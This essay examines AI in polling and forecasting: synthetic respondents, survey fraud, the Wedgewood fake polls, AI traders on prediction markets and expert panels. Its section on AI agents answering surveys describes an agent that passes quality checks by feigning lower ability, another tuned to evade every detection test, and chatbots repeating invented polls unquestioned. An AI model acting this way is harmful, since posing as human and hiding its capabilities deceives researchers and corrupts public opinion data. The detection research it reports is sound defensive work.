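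The other successes were also on questions that are easy for a model to predict. Party loyalty makes most votes predictable, and pollsters ask about presidential approval every week, so a model has read many recent answers. On newer or less prominent questions, Morris and colleagues' errors reached 12.8 points. Using 5,000 personas instead of 500 lowered their average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the personas' errors had been independent, the increase would have cut the average error by about two-thirds. It barely fell because all the personas came from the same system and shared its mistakes.

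Studies of digital twins show the same gap between matching a group and predicting an individual's answers. One study built twins of more than 1,000 people from long interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a standard social survey. That score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later, so if they repeat 80% of them, a twin that matches 68% scores 85%. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.20 between a twin's answers and the real person's, so the twins explained about 4% of the variation between people's answers. Twins can have high accuracy and low correlation. If 85% of people say yes to a question, twins that always say yes are right 85% of the time but don't help identify the people who say no.

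Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found that an older ChatGPT model gave much less varied answers than real respondents. The same prompt produced different results over three months, even though public opinion may not have changed.

Synthetic answers look more useful for preparing a survey than for replacing one. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* used them to train a questionnaire that picks the best next question for each real participant. Claudio Novelli of Yale told Karpas that a political party could use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to join an alliance or to learn how voters understand politics. A bad guess while brainstorming does little harm, and the party can still ask real voters afterwards.

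### AI agents that answer real surveys

Language models can also corrupt surveys meant for people. Many cheap online polls are "opt-in", which means that anyone can sign up, usually for a small payment. Sean Westwood built an AI agent to take such surveys by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports that the agent passed 99.8% of the quality checks, including logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that a machine can do easily and a person can't. The agent has to pretend to be less able than it is to pass the reverse shibboleths.

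Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not measure how many were already answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he had overstated the threat and mixed up separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, then tried to count the agents. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent and to respondents on seven online platforms. Five tests worked well. People rarely failed them, and ordinary AI agents often did. The best one checked whether respondents typed too fast or too evenly, or pasted text in unusual ways, as agents do. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read.

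Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight's own panel and 41.0% on Amazon's MTurk, the worst of the seven. Some who failed may have been people pasting in text from elsewhere. Either way, they distorted the results on MTurk. Respondents there rated using AI to fill in surveys as much more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference shrank and was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed.

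One agent escaped detection completely, but its designer knew every test in advance and kept improving the agent until it passed. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money.

That reasoning applies to fraudsters who want the payment, but not to people who want to change the result. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people would have shown a tie. If undetected agents replace 50 of the respondents and all back the same candidate, that candidate leads by five points. At $6.23 each, the agents would cost about $310. The main obstacle would be opening 50 accounts, and Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates have enrolment checks that seem to prevent this.

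Detecting AI use is harder from the answers alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing methods performed close to chance at identifying surveys completed by agents. A simple method that combined four cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests also don't reliably catch a real person who gets a chatbot to write part of a reply. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question.

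Screening out bogus respondents can make a poll less accurate. Pew Research Center (2026) tried three ways of removing them from opt-in samples, and all three slightly increased the samples' overestimate of Democratic support in 2024. Bogus respondents tend to say they voted for the winner, which in 2024 was Trump, so their false answers had offset part of the samples' bias toward Democrats.

Pew's solution is to pick home addresses at random and invite people by post instead of letting them sign up. Kennedy calculates that someone running five fake accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month. On Pew's panel, where people take fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 each, a cheat could make $22 a month. People could still ask a chatbot for help, but not on a large scale. Deane (2026) adds, in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using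 AI in our work*, that Pew will not use AI to create or model public opinion. These practices make polls slower and more expensive.

### Wedgewood Polls

The Wedgewood fraud was cruder and needed no AI agents. Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 with a survey of Louisiana's Senate primary, then released numbers for many of the closest races. On 20 October it admitted that it had invented almost all of its numbers, and called this an experiment to see how easily a fake pollster could win acceptance. By then *The New York Times*, Silver Bulletin, Decision Desk HQ and FiftyPlusOne had included its figures in their polling averages.

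Several of these organisations had made checks. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the *Times* asked who the pollsters were, how they drew and weighted their samples and who funded them. FiftyPlusOne received two names, confirmed that one of them had worked in polling and reviewed the firm's statement of methods. A dishonest pollster can answer all of these questions. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) explain in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that Wedgewood was caught only after it shared raw survey data on 15 October. They investigated the data and asked the firm for comment, and it published its confession instead of replying.

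The fake polls had already spread to AI products. Innovating for the Public Good had been asking seven AI and search services common voter questions about 63 competitive races since July. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the 151,872 answers quoted a Wedgewood poll. That is only about one in 175, but those 869 answers concerned just 15 races. If the answers were spread evenly across races, about one in 40 answers on those 15 contained invented data.

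None of the answers cited Wedgewood's website. Most cited sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin (481 answers) and RealClearPolling (261), and 97 cited FiftyPlusOne itself. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false figures in 298 answers, ChatGPT in 258, Claude in 147 and Google's Gemini in 13. Of 122 answers about Georgia's races, 34 presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest survey, and none that the monitors reviewed questioned the pollster.

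The number looked more reliable at each step, as an unknown firm's claim became a row in a respected table and then a chatbot's statement with a respectable link. How much a fake poll changes the odds depends on how many real polls are averaged with it. Suppose four real polls show a candidate ahead by 3 points and a fake one shows her behind by 7. The fake poll cuts her lead in a plain average from 3 points to 1. If the margin of error on the lead is 5 points, her chance of winning falls from 88% to 65%. Models like Silver's reduce the damage by giving less weight to pollsters without a record, but a chatbot that quotes only the newest poll passes on the whole error if that poll is the fake one.

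Mallory McMorrow, who was seeking a Democratic nomination in Michigan, said that after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her in single digits, her fundraising "dried up" and reporters began asking whether she would withdraw. She later withdrew. Nobody can tell whether she would have stayed in without the poll, but this kind of self-fulfilling forecast is most plausible in a primary.

Relatively few voters would have seen the false numbers through AI. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share of US adults who had asked chatbots for it at 8%. That is lower than the one in seven voters reported for 2024, perhaps because the surveys covered different groups and kinds of use. Many more people saw the trackers directly. The case matters more as an example of who checks polls. Specialists caught the fraud by asking for the raw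 data, and Greenwood reports that discrepancies in the numbers prompted their questions. Spotting a discrepancy usually requires some genuine polls for comparison, so fakes would be harder to find in a race that few real pollsters covered.

### Who pays for the interviews

Good polls are becoming scarcer for reasons that have little to do with AI forecasters. Dimock writes that the cost of high-quality polling has risen quickly, that such polls have become rarer relative to cheap opt-in ones, and that some states and localities have no reliable data. Pew's surveys are expensive partly because it sends invitations by post and conducts interviews by phone.

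A news organisation pays for a poll mainly to gain readers and a reputation for original reporting. AI answers reduce both. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found, in data from March 2025, that people who saw an AI summary at the top of their search results were less likely to visit the websites below it. A chatbot can easily summarise a polling table in one sentence. The pollster may not get the credit either, since the Wedgewood answers linked to sites that collect polls and never to the firm that had supposedly done the interviews.

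This is a familiar problem with goods that everyone can use once someone has paid for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state poll costs $40,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of twenty forecasters, exchanges and news sites. The poll is worth $100,000 to them together, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that another did. AI forecasters add users who don't pay and draw away some of the readers who made the poll worthwhile for a newspaper.

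Small donors have filled some gaps. Wedgewood says its one genuine poll was a survey of Nebraska that supporters paid for. The head of data science at a rival polling site had contributed his own money to help a young firm. Donors will probably be more careful next time, which will make it harder for honest newcomers to raise money.

Campaigns and traders have stronger reasons to pay for polls, but they also have reasons to keep the results private. The French trader who commissioned surveys in 2024 made his money because other people had not seen them. If private polls replaced public ones, the public would get their information only through market prices. An AI forecaster that used those prices might remain accurate, but its readers could not examine the polls behind the odds.

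AI companies could pay pollsters for their data, and so could the exchanges, since a contract on a Senate race attracts more interest when there is news about the race. Both would be buying evidence about who will win. They would have little reason to ask what people think about rents, because the only way to settle a bet on public opinion is to run another poll. A pollster who has already found 1,000 people and persuaded them to answer an election survey can add a question about rents at little cost. If the election survey disappears, someone has to pay for the whole sample just to ask that question.

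## What happens to prediction markets when the traders are AI

Prediction markets reward research, because a trader who learns something before the price reflects it can profit. AI traders could research far more questions. They could also weaken the incentive to do research by inferring information from other people's trades so quickly that gathering new facts is no longer profitable.

### How a trade moves a price

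Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers. A small market can use an automated dealer instead, which always quotes a price and so works even when only one person wants to trade. The economist Robin Hanson developed the best-known rule for such a dealer, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the dealer has sold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, each of which pays £1 if it turns out right, the price of Yes is

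price = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

The number *b* sets how many shares it takes to move the price. Suppose *b* is 100, the price is 50p, and a trader estimates from her evidence that the event has a 75% chance. She buys about 110 shares, which raises the price to 75p and costs her £69.31. She gains £40.55 if the event happens and loses the £69.31 if it doesn't, so her expected gain is £13.08. Raising the price to 80p would cost another £22.31 for shares that she thinks are worth £21.58, so she stops at 75p, which matches her estimate.

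The dealer loses money by paying traders for information, and someone has to cover that loss. If the dealer opens at 50p, the loss cannot exceed *b* × ln 2, or £69.31, however many people trade.

### Can AI agents read each other's trades?

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) used this rule to test whether AI traders can pool what they know. In each market, three agents traded on whether a company would reach a profit target. They held private clues about sales in countries A, B and C, which together always determined the answer.

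In the easiest version, the answer was yes if sales were good in at least two of three countries, and each agent knew about one country. Sales were good in all three. The first agent knows only that sales in A were good, so it should move the price to 75p. The second can work out that sales in A were good, because bad sales would have produced a price of 25p. It also knows that sales in B were good, so it should push the price almost to £1.

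In the hardest version, the answer was yes only if sales were good in exactly two of three countries. The first agent knew about sales in B and C, the second about A and C, and the third about A and B. Sales were again good everywhere, so the right price was zero. The first agent can't tell whether two or three countries had good sales, so it should set the price at 50p. The other agents can then rule out bad sales in both B and C, which would have made the answer a certain no. If sales in C had been bad, the second agent would therefore have known that sales in B were good and, since it also knew about A, would have known the answer. But sales in C were good, so it can't tell and should leave the price at 50p. The third agent, which already knows that sales in A and B were good, should conclude from the unchanged price that sales in C were good too, and move the price to zero.

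Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The typical market gave the right answer a probability of almost 100% in the two easiest versions, 73% in the third and 50% in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. Public comments, longer trading and instructions to plan ahead made no detectable difference. Telling agents how earlier markets had gone also made no detectable difference, although they then revealed less in their public comments and misstated their clues more often.

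In April, Galanis repeated the test in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets that finished within 10p of the right price.

| Version | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, better models mostly turned confidently wrong prices into undecided ones. Across all the January teams, 30% of the hardest markets finished close to the wrong answer. In April only 10% did, but two-thirds finished near 50p.

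People have much the same limit, since they rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Galanis cites 664 laboratory markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. Newer models have also replaced the April models. And a Senate market probably depends more on noticing that a well-informed person is buying, a simple step that those models handled well.

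### When every trader reads the same news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were AI agents and the rest bought and sold at random. The more AI agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, for all three models tested. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents could see a signal of the true value and only had to trade on it.

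The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline, and the market was less stable than one with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time.

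Ross and colleagues call this systemic risk, meaning instability that spreads because many participants act alike. They tested how alike the models were by giving seven of them the same 64 trading scenarios and subtracting the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. What remained was so correlated that averaging any number of models removed only about half its variance, so N_eff could never exceed about two. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, whether or not the same company had made them, though seven models is a small sample for establishing a trend.

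The test with false commentary was extreme because every agent received an instruction to trade on a lower value, and no one in the market had independent information to bet the other way. A real market would have such people as long as they found trading worthwhile.

### Bots, founders and losing traders

Software already does much of the trading on live markets. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, an April 2026 Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, classified a Polymarket account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 in total. Bots averaged 89 trades a day, compared with 2.2 for other accounts. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports from the same analysis that 5% of accounts did 75% of the trading.

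Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used Kalshi data to show that traders with more than 5,000 trades already made 79% of the volume in the exchange's 2024 election markets. Those markets had opened only a month before the vote, so these traders averaged more than 150 trades a day, which few people could place by hand.

These figures count all automated trading, including simple scripts that copy prices from one exchange to another, so the share that comes from AI forecasters is unknown. Volume is also a poor measure because some traders buy and sell the same contracts to themselves. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that such "wash trading" made up 25% of Polymarket's volume over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). AI's share will probably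 grow. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

The most striking reports of AI profits come from people who sell AI forecasts. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25% and the prediction markets by similar margins. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes them, but founders whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it. The first founder did not expect to repeat that return, because his system had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar AI were competing for the rest.

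Accurate forecasts do not guarantee a profit, because trading costs money. Kalshi's fee for accepting someone else's price is 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, so a trader who puts the chance at 51% should expect to lose money by buying at that price. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026 with $1,000 for each. An agent built on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and already dated model, lost 2.8%, while a simple rule that bought after sharp falls and sold after sharp rises gained 1.7%. Four events reveal little about the best systems, but the agent's loss shows how quickly frequent trading can lose money.

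Levine (2026) points out in *The Robots Make the Predictions* that traders' profits come from other traders' losses. Polymarket's bots gained $131 million as a group from the start of 2025, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most bots also lost money, and the profits went mainly to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of winners took 76.5% of all profits. The winners tended to post prices and wait, while the losers accepted the prices on offer.

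Finance researcher Joshua Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the correct outcome more often than bots but lost money because they bought late and paid too much. Suppose a person pays 90 cents each for $1 contracts that pay out 85% of the time, while a bot pays 40 cents each for contracts that pay out 45% of the time. The person is right almost twice as often but loses an average of 5 cents per contract, and the bot gains 5 cents.

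### Who would still pay to find things out?

Local knowledge can be worth less than the cost of competing with faster traders. For example, a resident of Des Moines might make ten one-share trades on Iowa's Senate race. In one, she uses something unpublished that she learned at a rally, and she gains 10 cents. In the other nine, she reacts to news that an AI system read minutes earlier, and she loses 2 cents each time. She loses 8 cents overall, and if she gives up, the market loses the local information she would have traded on.

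The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained the general problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose research costs money and prices immediately reveal whatever anyone learns. Someone who pays for research then does no better than someone who reads the price for free, so nobody pays. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and one person could profit by doing the research. A market in which prices reveal everything therefore cannot last.

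Markets work in their model because some people trade for reasons unrelated to information. These trades make the price a less exact signal of what informed traders know, so informed traders can profit before everyone else works it out. Prices settle where the profit from research just covers its cost, so cheaper research makes prices more informative.

In Galanis's easiest market, the third agent's clue is as good as the others', but the agent earns nothing from it because the price has already reached the right answer. If clues had cost £1 each, that agent would have lost £1 by buying one.

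Fast rivals can also take the reward from the first person to learn something. Suppose the trader in the earlier example paid £10 for the evidence that moved her from 50% to 75%. She expected to gain £13.08, so the evidence was worth buying. If AI traders guess what she knows once she has pushed the price to 60p, and take it to 75p themselves, her expected gain falls to £8.10, less than the evidence cost. The AI traders were right to follow her, but next time she does not buy the evidence, so they have no one to follow and the price stays at 50p. Something like this may already happen in stock markets. Galanis cites research by Brian Weller (2018), who found that algorithmic trading can reduce how much information is gathered, so prices reflect less about companies' underlying value.

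A market does not need most of its traders to be well informed. Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right outcome, according to The Jerusalem Post. But well-informed traders need someone to trade against. On Kalshi in 2024, people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns, while the busiest traders favoured Trump and had the highest. If casual bettors tire of losing and stop betting, well-informed traders will earn less.

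Insiders would be the last traders to leave, because they don't have to pay for their information. AI can drive out a trader who pays for surveys much more easily than an official who knows the date of an air strike. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that 52% of longshot bets in military markets won, far more than longshots should. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and then became inactive. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, although they traded on too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy.

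### When good advice discourages learning

Much useful knowledge comes from people who are not paid for it, such as those who explain a state's politics on a forum. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice affects these contributions.

Each person in the model needs general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and specific knowledge, such as which investments suit their own circumstances. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When people study, they gain specific knowledge for themselves and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to study. If AI gives them accurate specific advice, they study less and so add less to general knowledge.

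The stock also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* is the precision of general knowledge, *L* is what people's learning adds and *V* is how much the world shifts between periods, then

next period's *X* = 1 / (*V* + 1/(*X* + *L*)).

Suppose the stock of general knowledge *X* is 4 and *V* is 0.05. The stock then stays at 4 if learning *L* is 1. If AI advice halves learning, the stock falls to 3.67. Less general knowledge makes specific knowledge less valuable, so people study even less and the stock keeps falling.

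Whether the stock of knowledge falls to zero depends on how readily people cut back on studying. The burden of studying with effort *e* is *e*^α/α, and an α close to 1 means that effort responds strongly to rewards. When the stock is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If α is 1.5, people's actual effort falls only to a half, and the stock recovers. If α is 1.2, effort falls to 18%, and the stock shrinks towards nothing. When α is below 1.25, a society with plenty of knowledge can keep it only if AI advice stays below a certain level of accuracy. Above that level, knowledge collapses from any starting point, even though each person was right to follow the advice.

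Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people can be better off with less accurate AI advice, and that regulators might deliberately reduce its accuracy. They also conclude that better ways of sharing human knowledge help in every case. As early evidence of the mechanism, they cite falling activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT covers well.

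The main version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In a version where AI does add some, knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero, unless AI's contribution can fully replace people's. An AI forecaster that reads Ethiopian election results in Amharic arguably does add to general knowledge. No one has measured α for forecasting, so the model shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. The model also leaves out markets, which pay people for sharing what they know. If AI erodes unpaid contributions, that payment will matter more.

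### Cheap research and small markets

AI could also make research so cheap that markets spread to questions nobody bets on now. Most existing markets are tiny. The largest 1% of events accounted for 64% of Polymarket's trading, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The Anti-Corruption Data Collective puts the median market's trading volume at $5,817.

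Small markets tend to be less accurate. Crane and Strumpf found that in the 2024 presidential race, prices on the exchanges without tight betting limits had daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better), against 0.241 to 0.252 for the poll-based models. But in Kalshi's markets on 24 House races, which opened six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 in total, FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241, only slightly better than forecasting 50% every time.

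Alexander argues that a lack of money limits prediction markets. Few questions attract enough of it to draw top forecasters away from their jobs. AI brings the cost of research close to zero, so hundreds of agents could bet on each question, and anyone could ask a question and get a price.

The scoring rule lets us check this. Suppose a sponsor opens a market at 50 cents with *b* = 1,000, risking at most $693. An AI forecaster that correctly puts the chance at 60% expects to earn about $20 by moving the price there. That is far less than a superforecaster study costs, but more than the $8 that Alexander paid for an AI forecast. Trades like this would be profitable on thousands of small questions if sponsors can be found.

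Trading profits cannot cover the costs of hundreds of agents per question. If the first agent to reach a 60% forecast earns $20 by trading on it, a second with the same forecast earns nothing. If each had an equal chance of being first, the $20 would cover the costs of two agents at $8 each, but a hundred agents could spend only 20 cents each. This limit matters less than it seems, because a hundred agents with similar errors are worth only one or two independent forecasters. Cheap AI lowers the cost of reading what others have published, but not of interviewing 1,000 people in Iowa.

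Daily temperature markets show that small, frequent markets can improve on good public forecasts. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices in seven American cities with six public forecasts, over 7,590 city-days. Each contract covers a narrow range of temperatures, so the prices together give an average forecast. An hour after trading opened on the previous day, the market's typical error was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the 2.70°F of the best public forecast, the National Weather Service's National Blend of Models.

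Traders can read every public forecast, so part of this lead may come from combining them well. Crosier tested this by building the best weighted combination of all six, using only earlier days to set the weights. The market beat this combination by 3%, which is the best estimate of what the traders added. An AI system could do most of what the traders did by blending public forecasts. Some of that 3% may come from watching live weather readings. The lead was largest where forecasting is hard, such as Chicago and New York in winter, and disappeared in Miami.

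The price also moved first. After the market and the National Blend disagreed, the Blend moved about four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it. Traders had therefore already priced in much of what later appeared in the official forecast. The study does not show who the traders were, and some were probably running their own weather models. Temperature also suits a market because results arrive every day and bad traders soon run out of money.

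### A common number when AI forecasters disagree

Alexander thinks prediction markets have been valuable because they are accurate and "canonical", meaning that they supply a common number. He expects AI to take away the advantage in accuracy, since asking a good AI forecaster will be easier and accurate enough. But he thinks having a common number will matter more than ever, because AIs from different companies might disagree about whether a president will do well, due to bias in training, pressure from a government or honest differences in method. A market can settle the dispute because the AI that wins money from the others has shown that it is the better forecaster, and people who trust none of the AIs can use the price, which combines all their forecasts.

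Profits can show whether an AI trader is skilled only on questions that resolve often. If an AI buys contracts at 50 cents that pay out 55% of the time, it gains 5 cents on average. But each bet wins or loses about 50 cents, so it takes around 400 independent bets to tell skill from luck. Temperature markets in seven cities could supply that many in about two months. Markets on Senate control, which is decided every two years, would take 800 years. An AI could build a reputation on other subjects and be trusted on elections because of it, but a bias about one political party might not show up in weather forecasts.

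In Crane and Strumpf's benchmark model, the market price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by the money behind them, so AIs with more money have more influence on it. If one company's AI bets $9 million on a 70% chance and another bets $1 million on 40%, the price is 67%. People who use the price to avoid relying on any one AI would mostly be getting the richest AI's forecast. If the AIs all make the same mistake, as Ross and colleagues' did, the price will reflect that mistake no matter which AI has the most money.

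People also have a reason to manipulate a price that everyone accepts as neutral. The usual defence is that other traders profit by pushing a manipulated price back, as bettors did in old New York. Galanis cites a field experiment by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025), who randomly shifted the prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. AI traders could correct such shifts much faster, but only if their forecasts don't rely on the price. The best mixture for Bridgewater's system on busy markets gave two-thirds of the weight to the market price and one-third to the system's own forecast. If someone pushed a price from 50% to 60% and the system's forecast stayed at 50%, the mixture would be about 57%, so a trader following it would undo only a third of the manipulation.

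Manipulators can also change the result that decides the bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within minutes, and finds signs of manipulation concentrated in Bitcoin, the most heavily traded. Prices in large markets are harder to manipulate by trading, but traders there can also win more by changing the outcome. A Senate election is harder to manipulate than the price of Bitcoin over five minutes, so the shared forecast for the election is safer from this kind of attack.

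AI traders should at least bring the odds on different prediction markets closer together. Before the midterms, Kalshi and Polymarket showed slightly different odds of a Democratic Senate. Software with accounts on both could close that gap in seconds if it were larger than the trading fees.

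## What is left for expert panels to do

Most of the questions that governments and companies care about do not attract the traders and money that a prediction market needs, so organisations have often turned to expert panels instead. AI forecasters now compete for that work. How much of it they can take over depends on the kind of question and on what the customer wants besides a numerical forecast.

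### The Delphi method

The best-known way to run a panel is the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and colleagues developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It works in four steps:

1. An organiser writes the question and picks the experts, who do not meet and usually do not know who else is taking part.
2. Each expert sends in an estimate and the reasons for it.
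3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their estimates. The organiser repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers stop moving, then reports the median.

Suppose five experts put the chance of a trade deal this year at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, for a median of 10%. The expert at 60% writes that negotiators have already agreed a draft, which the others did not know. The expert at 5% points out that one parliament has never approved such a deal in under a year. In the second round they give 5%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 40%, and the median is 30%. If the panel had stopped at the first median, its forecast would not have reflected the news of the draft.

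Anonymity lets people judge a reason without knowing the rank of the person who gave it, and change their minds without losing face. Because everyone answers before hearing from anyone else, the first round cannot produce an information cascade. Later rounds can still produce herding if people move towards the median only because it is the median. In RAND's first experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody could check whether the final answers were more accurate.

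*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a modern method similar to this one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discuss risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI in four stages over four months. It rewarded them for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Language models can also follow the Delphi procedure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel of models and suggests adding people to it.

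A panel also gives reasons for its forecast. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need them to know what would make the event more or less likely. AI forecasters write reasons too, but these may not fully explain the forecast. For instance, Bridgewater's system can produce reasoning that supports 70% and then publish 81%, because a formula adjusts the number at the end.

Panels and their organisers also decide exactly what to ask. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in the company's trials, AI-written questions relied on data that did not exist, had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer and missed the political context. The company sells question writing as a service and gives no figures for these problems.

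Finally, panel members can put their names to an answer. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants predictions to inform officials up to the point of decision but "human responsibility before deployment decisions are made", according to *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Harvard Kennedy School's account of a conference. But named experts can still give vague answers. Philip Tetlock said at the conference that prominent experts prefer phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, because an explicit number can only lower their status.

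### Short, well-defined questions

The case for AI is strongest when the customer wants one number on a clearly worded question. Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten whether a new project to end respiratory infections would halve Americans' colds by 2040. FutureSearch's forecast was 7%, close to Preseen's 8.8% and a human superforecaster's 5–10%, and it cost $8. At that price, a customer could buy 2,500 forecasts for the $20,000 that a panel study might cost.

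FutureSearch's system explained its 7% as a chain of things that all had to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research had failed. The project expected to need at least five to seven years to reach the market. People might not regularly use a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness, and the United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to prove. If each of four steps had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the total would be about 6%. If a vaccine expert raised one step to 90%, the total would rise to about 11%. Checking a single step takes far less of an expert's time than making a whole forecast.

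The agreement between the three forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three forecasters could read the same pessimistic experts and nobody will know the answer until 2040. Questions that resolve within months provide better evidence, and on those the best bots are now about level with Metaculus's professional forecasters. But the buyer has to choose the systems well. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, equivalent to forecasting 62% when the professionals forecast 70%.

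Good Judgment objects that benchmarks understate what a real panel can do. In ForecastBench's 2024 survey, an average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, working largely alone and with little time. Good Judgment usually assigns at least 16 to even its smallest commissions, and they discuss the question, update their forecasts and have "red teams" argue against the emerging view. Hatch writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that no leading AI company has accepted the firm's invitation to a contest on equal terms. The objection to the benchmarks is reasonable, since teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. But a slightly more accurate panel would still have to justify its higher price, and on most short questions it probably could not.

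### Questions without precedent

Alexander also asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not accept the forecasts. He thought the question was too unlike the ones these systems are good at.

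A forecaster can have an excellent record on short-term questions and still be badly wrong on long-term ones, because a small error in a monthly probability can grow over time. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 0.5%. On a question about the next month, the mistake adds only 0.000025 to the expected Brier score, which is far too little for any test to detect. Over 14 years, the true chance is about 82% and the forecaster would say 57%, which adds 0.06.

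Adjustments that developers have checked only on short questions raise the same doubt. Bridgewater's correction for timidity would turn a forecast of 10% into one of 2.2%. That seems to help on questions that resolve within months, but there is no evidence that it helps on treaties without precedent. (Bridgewater's system did not make either treaty forecast.)

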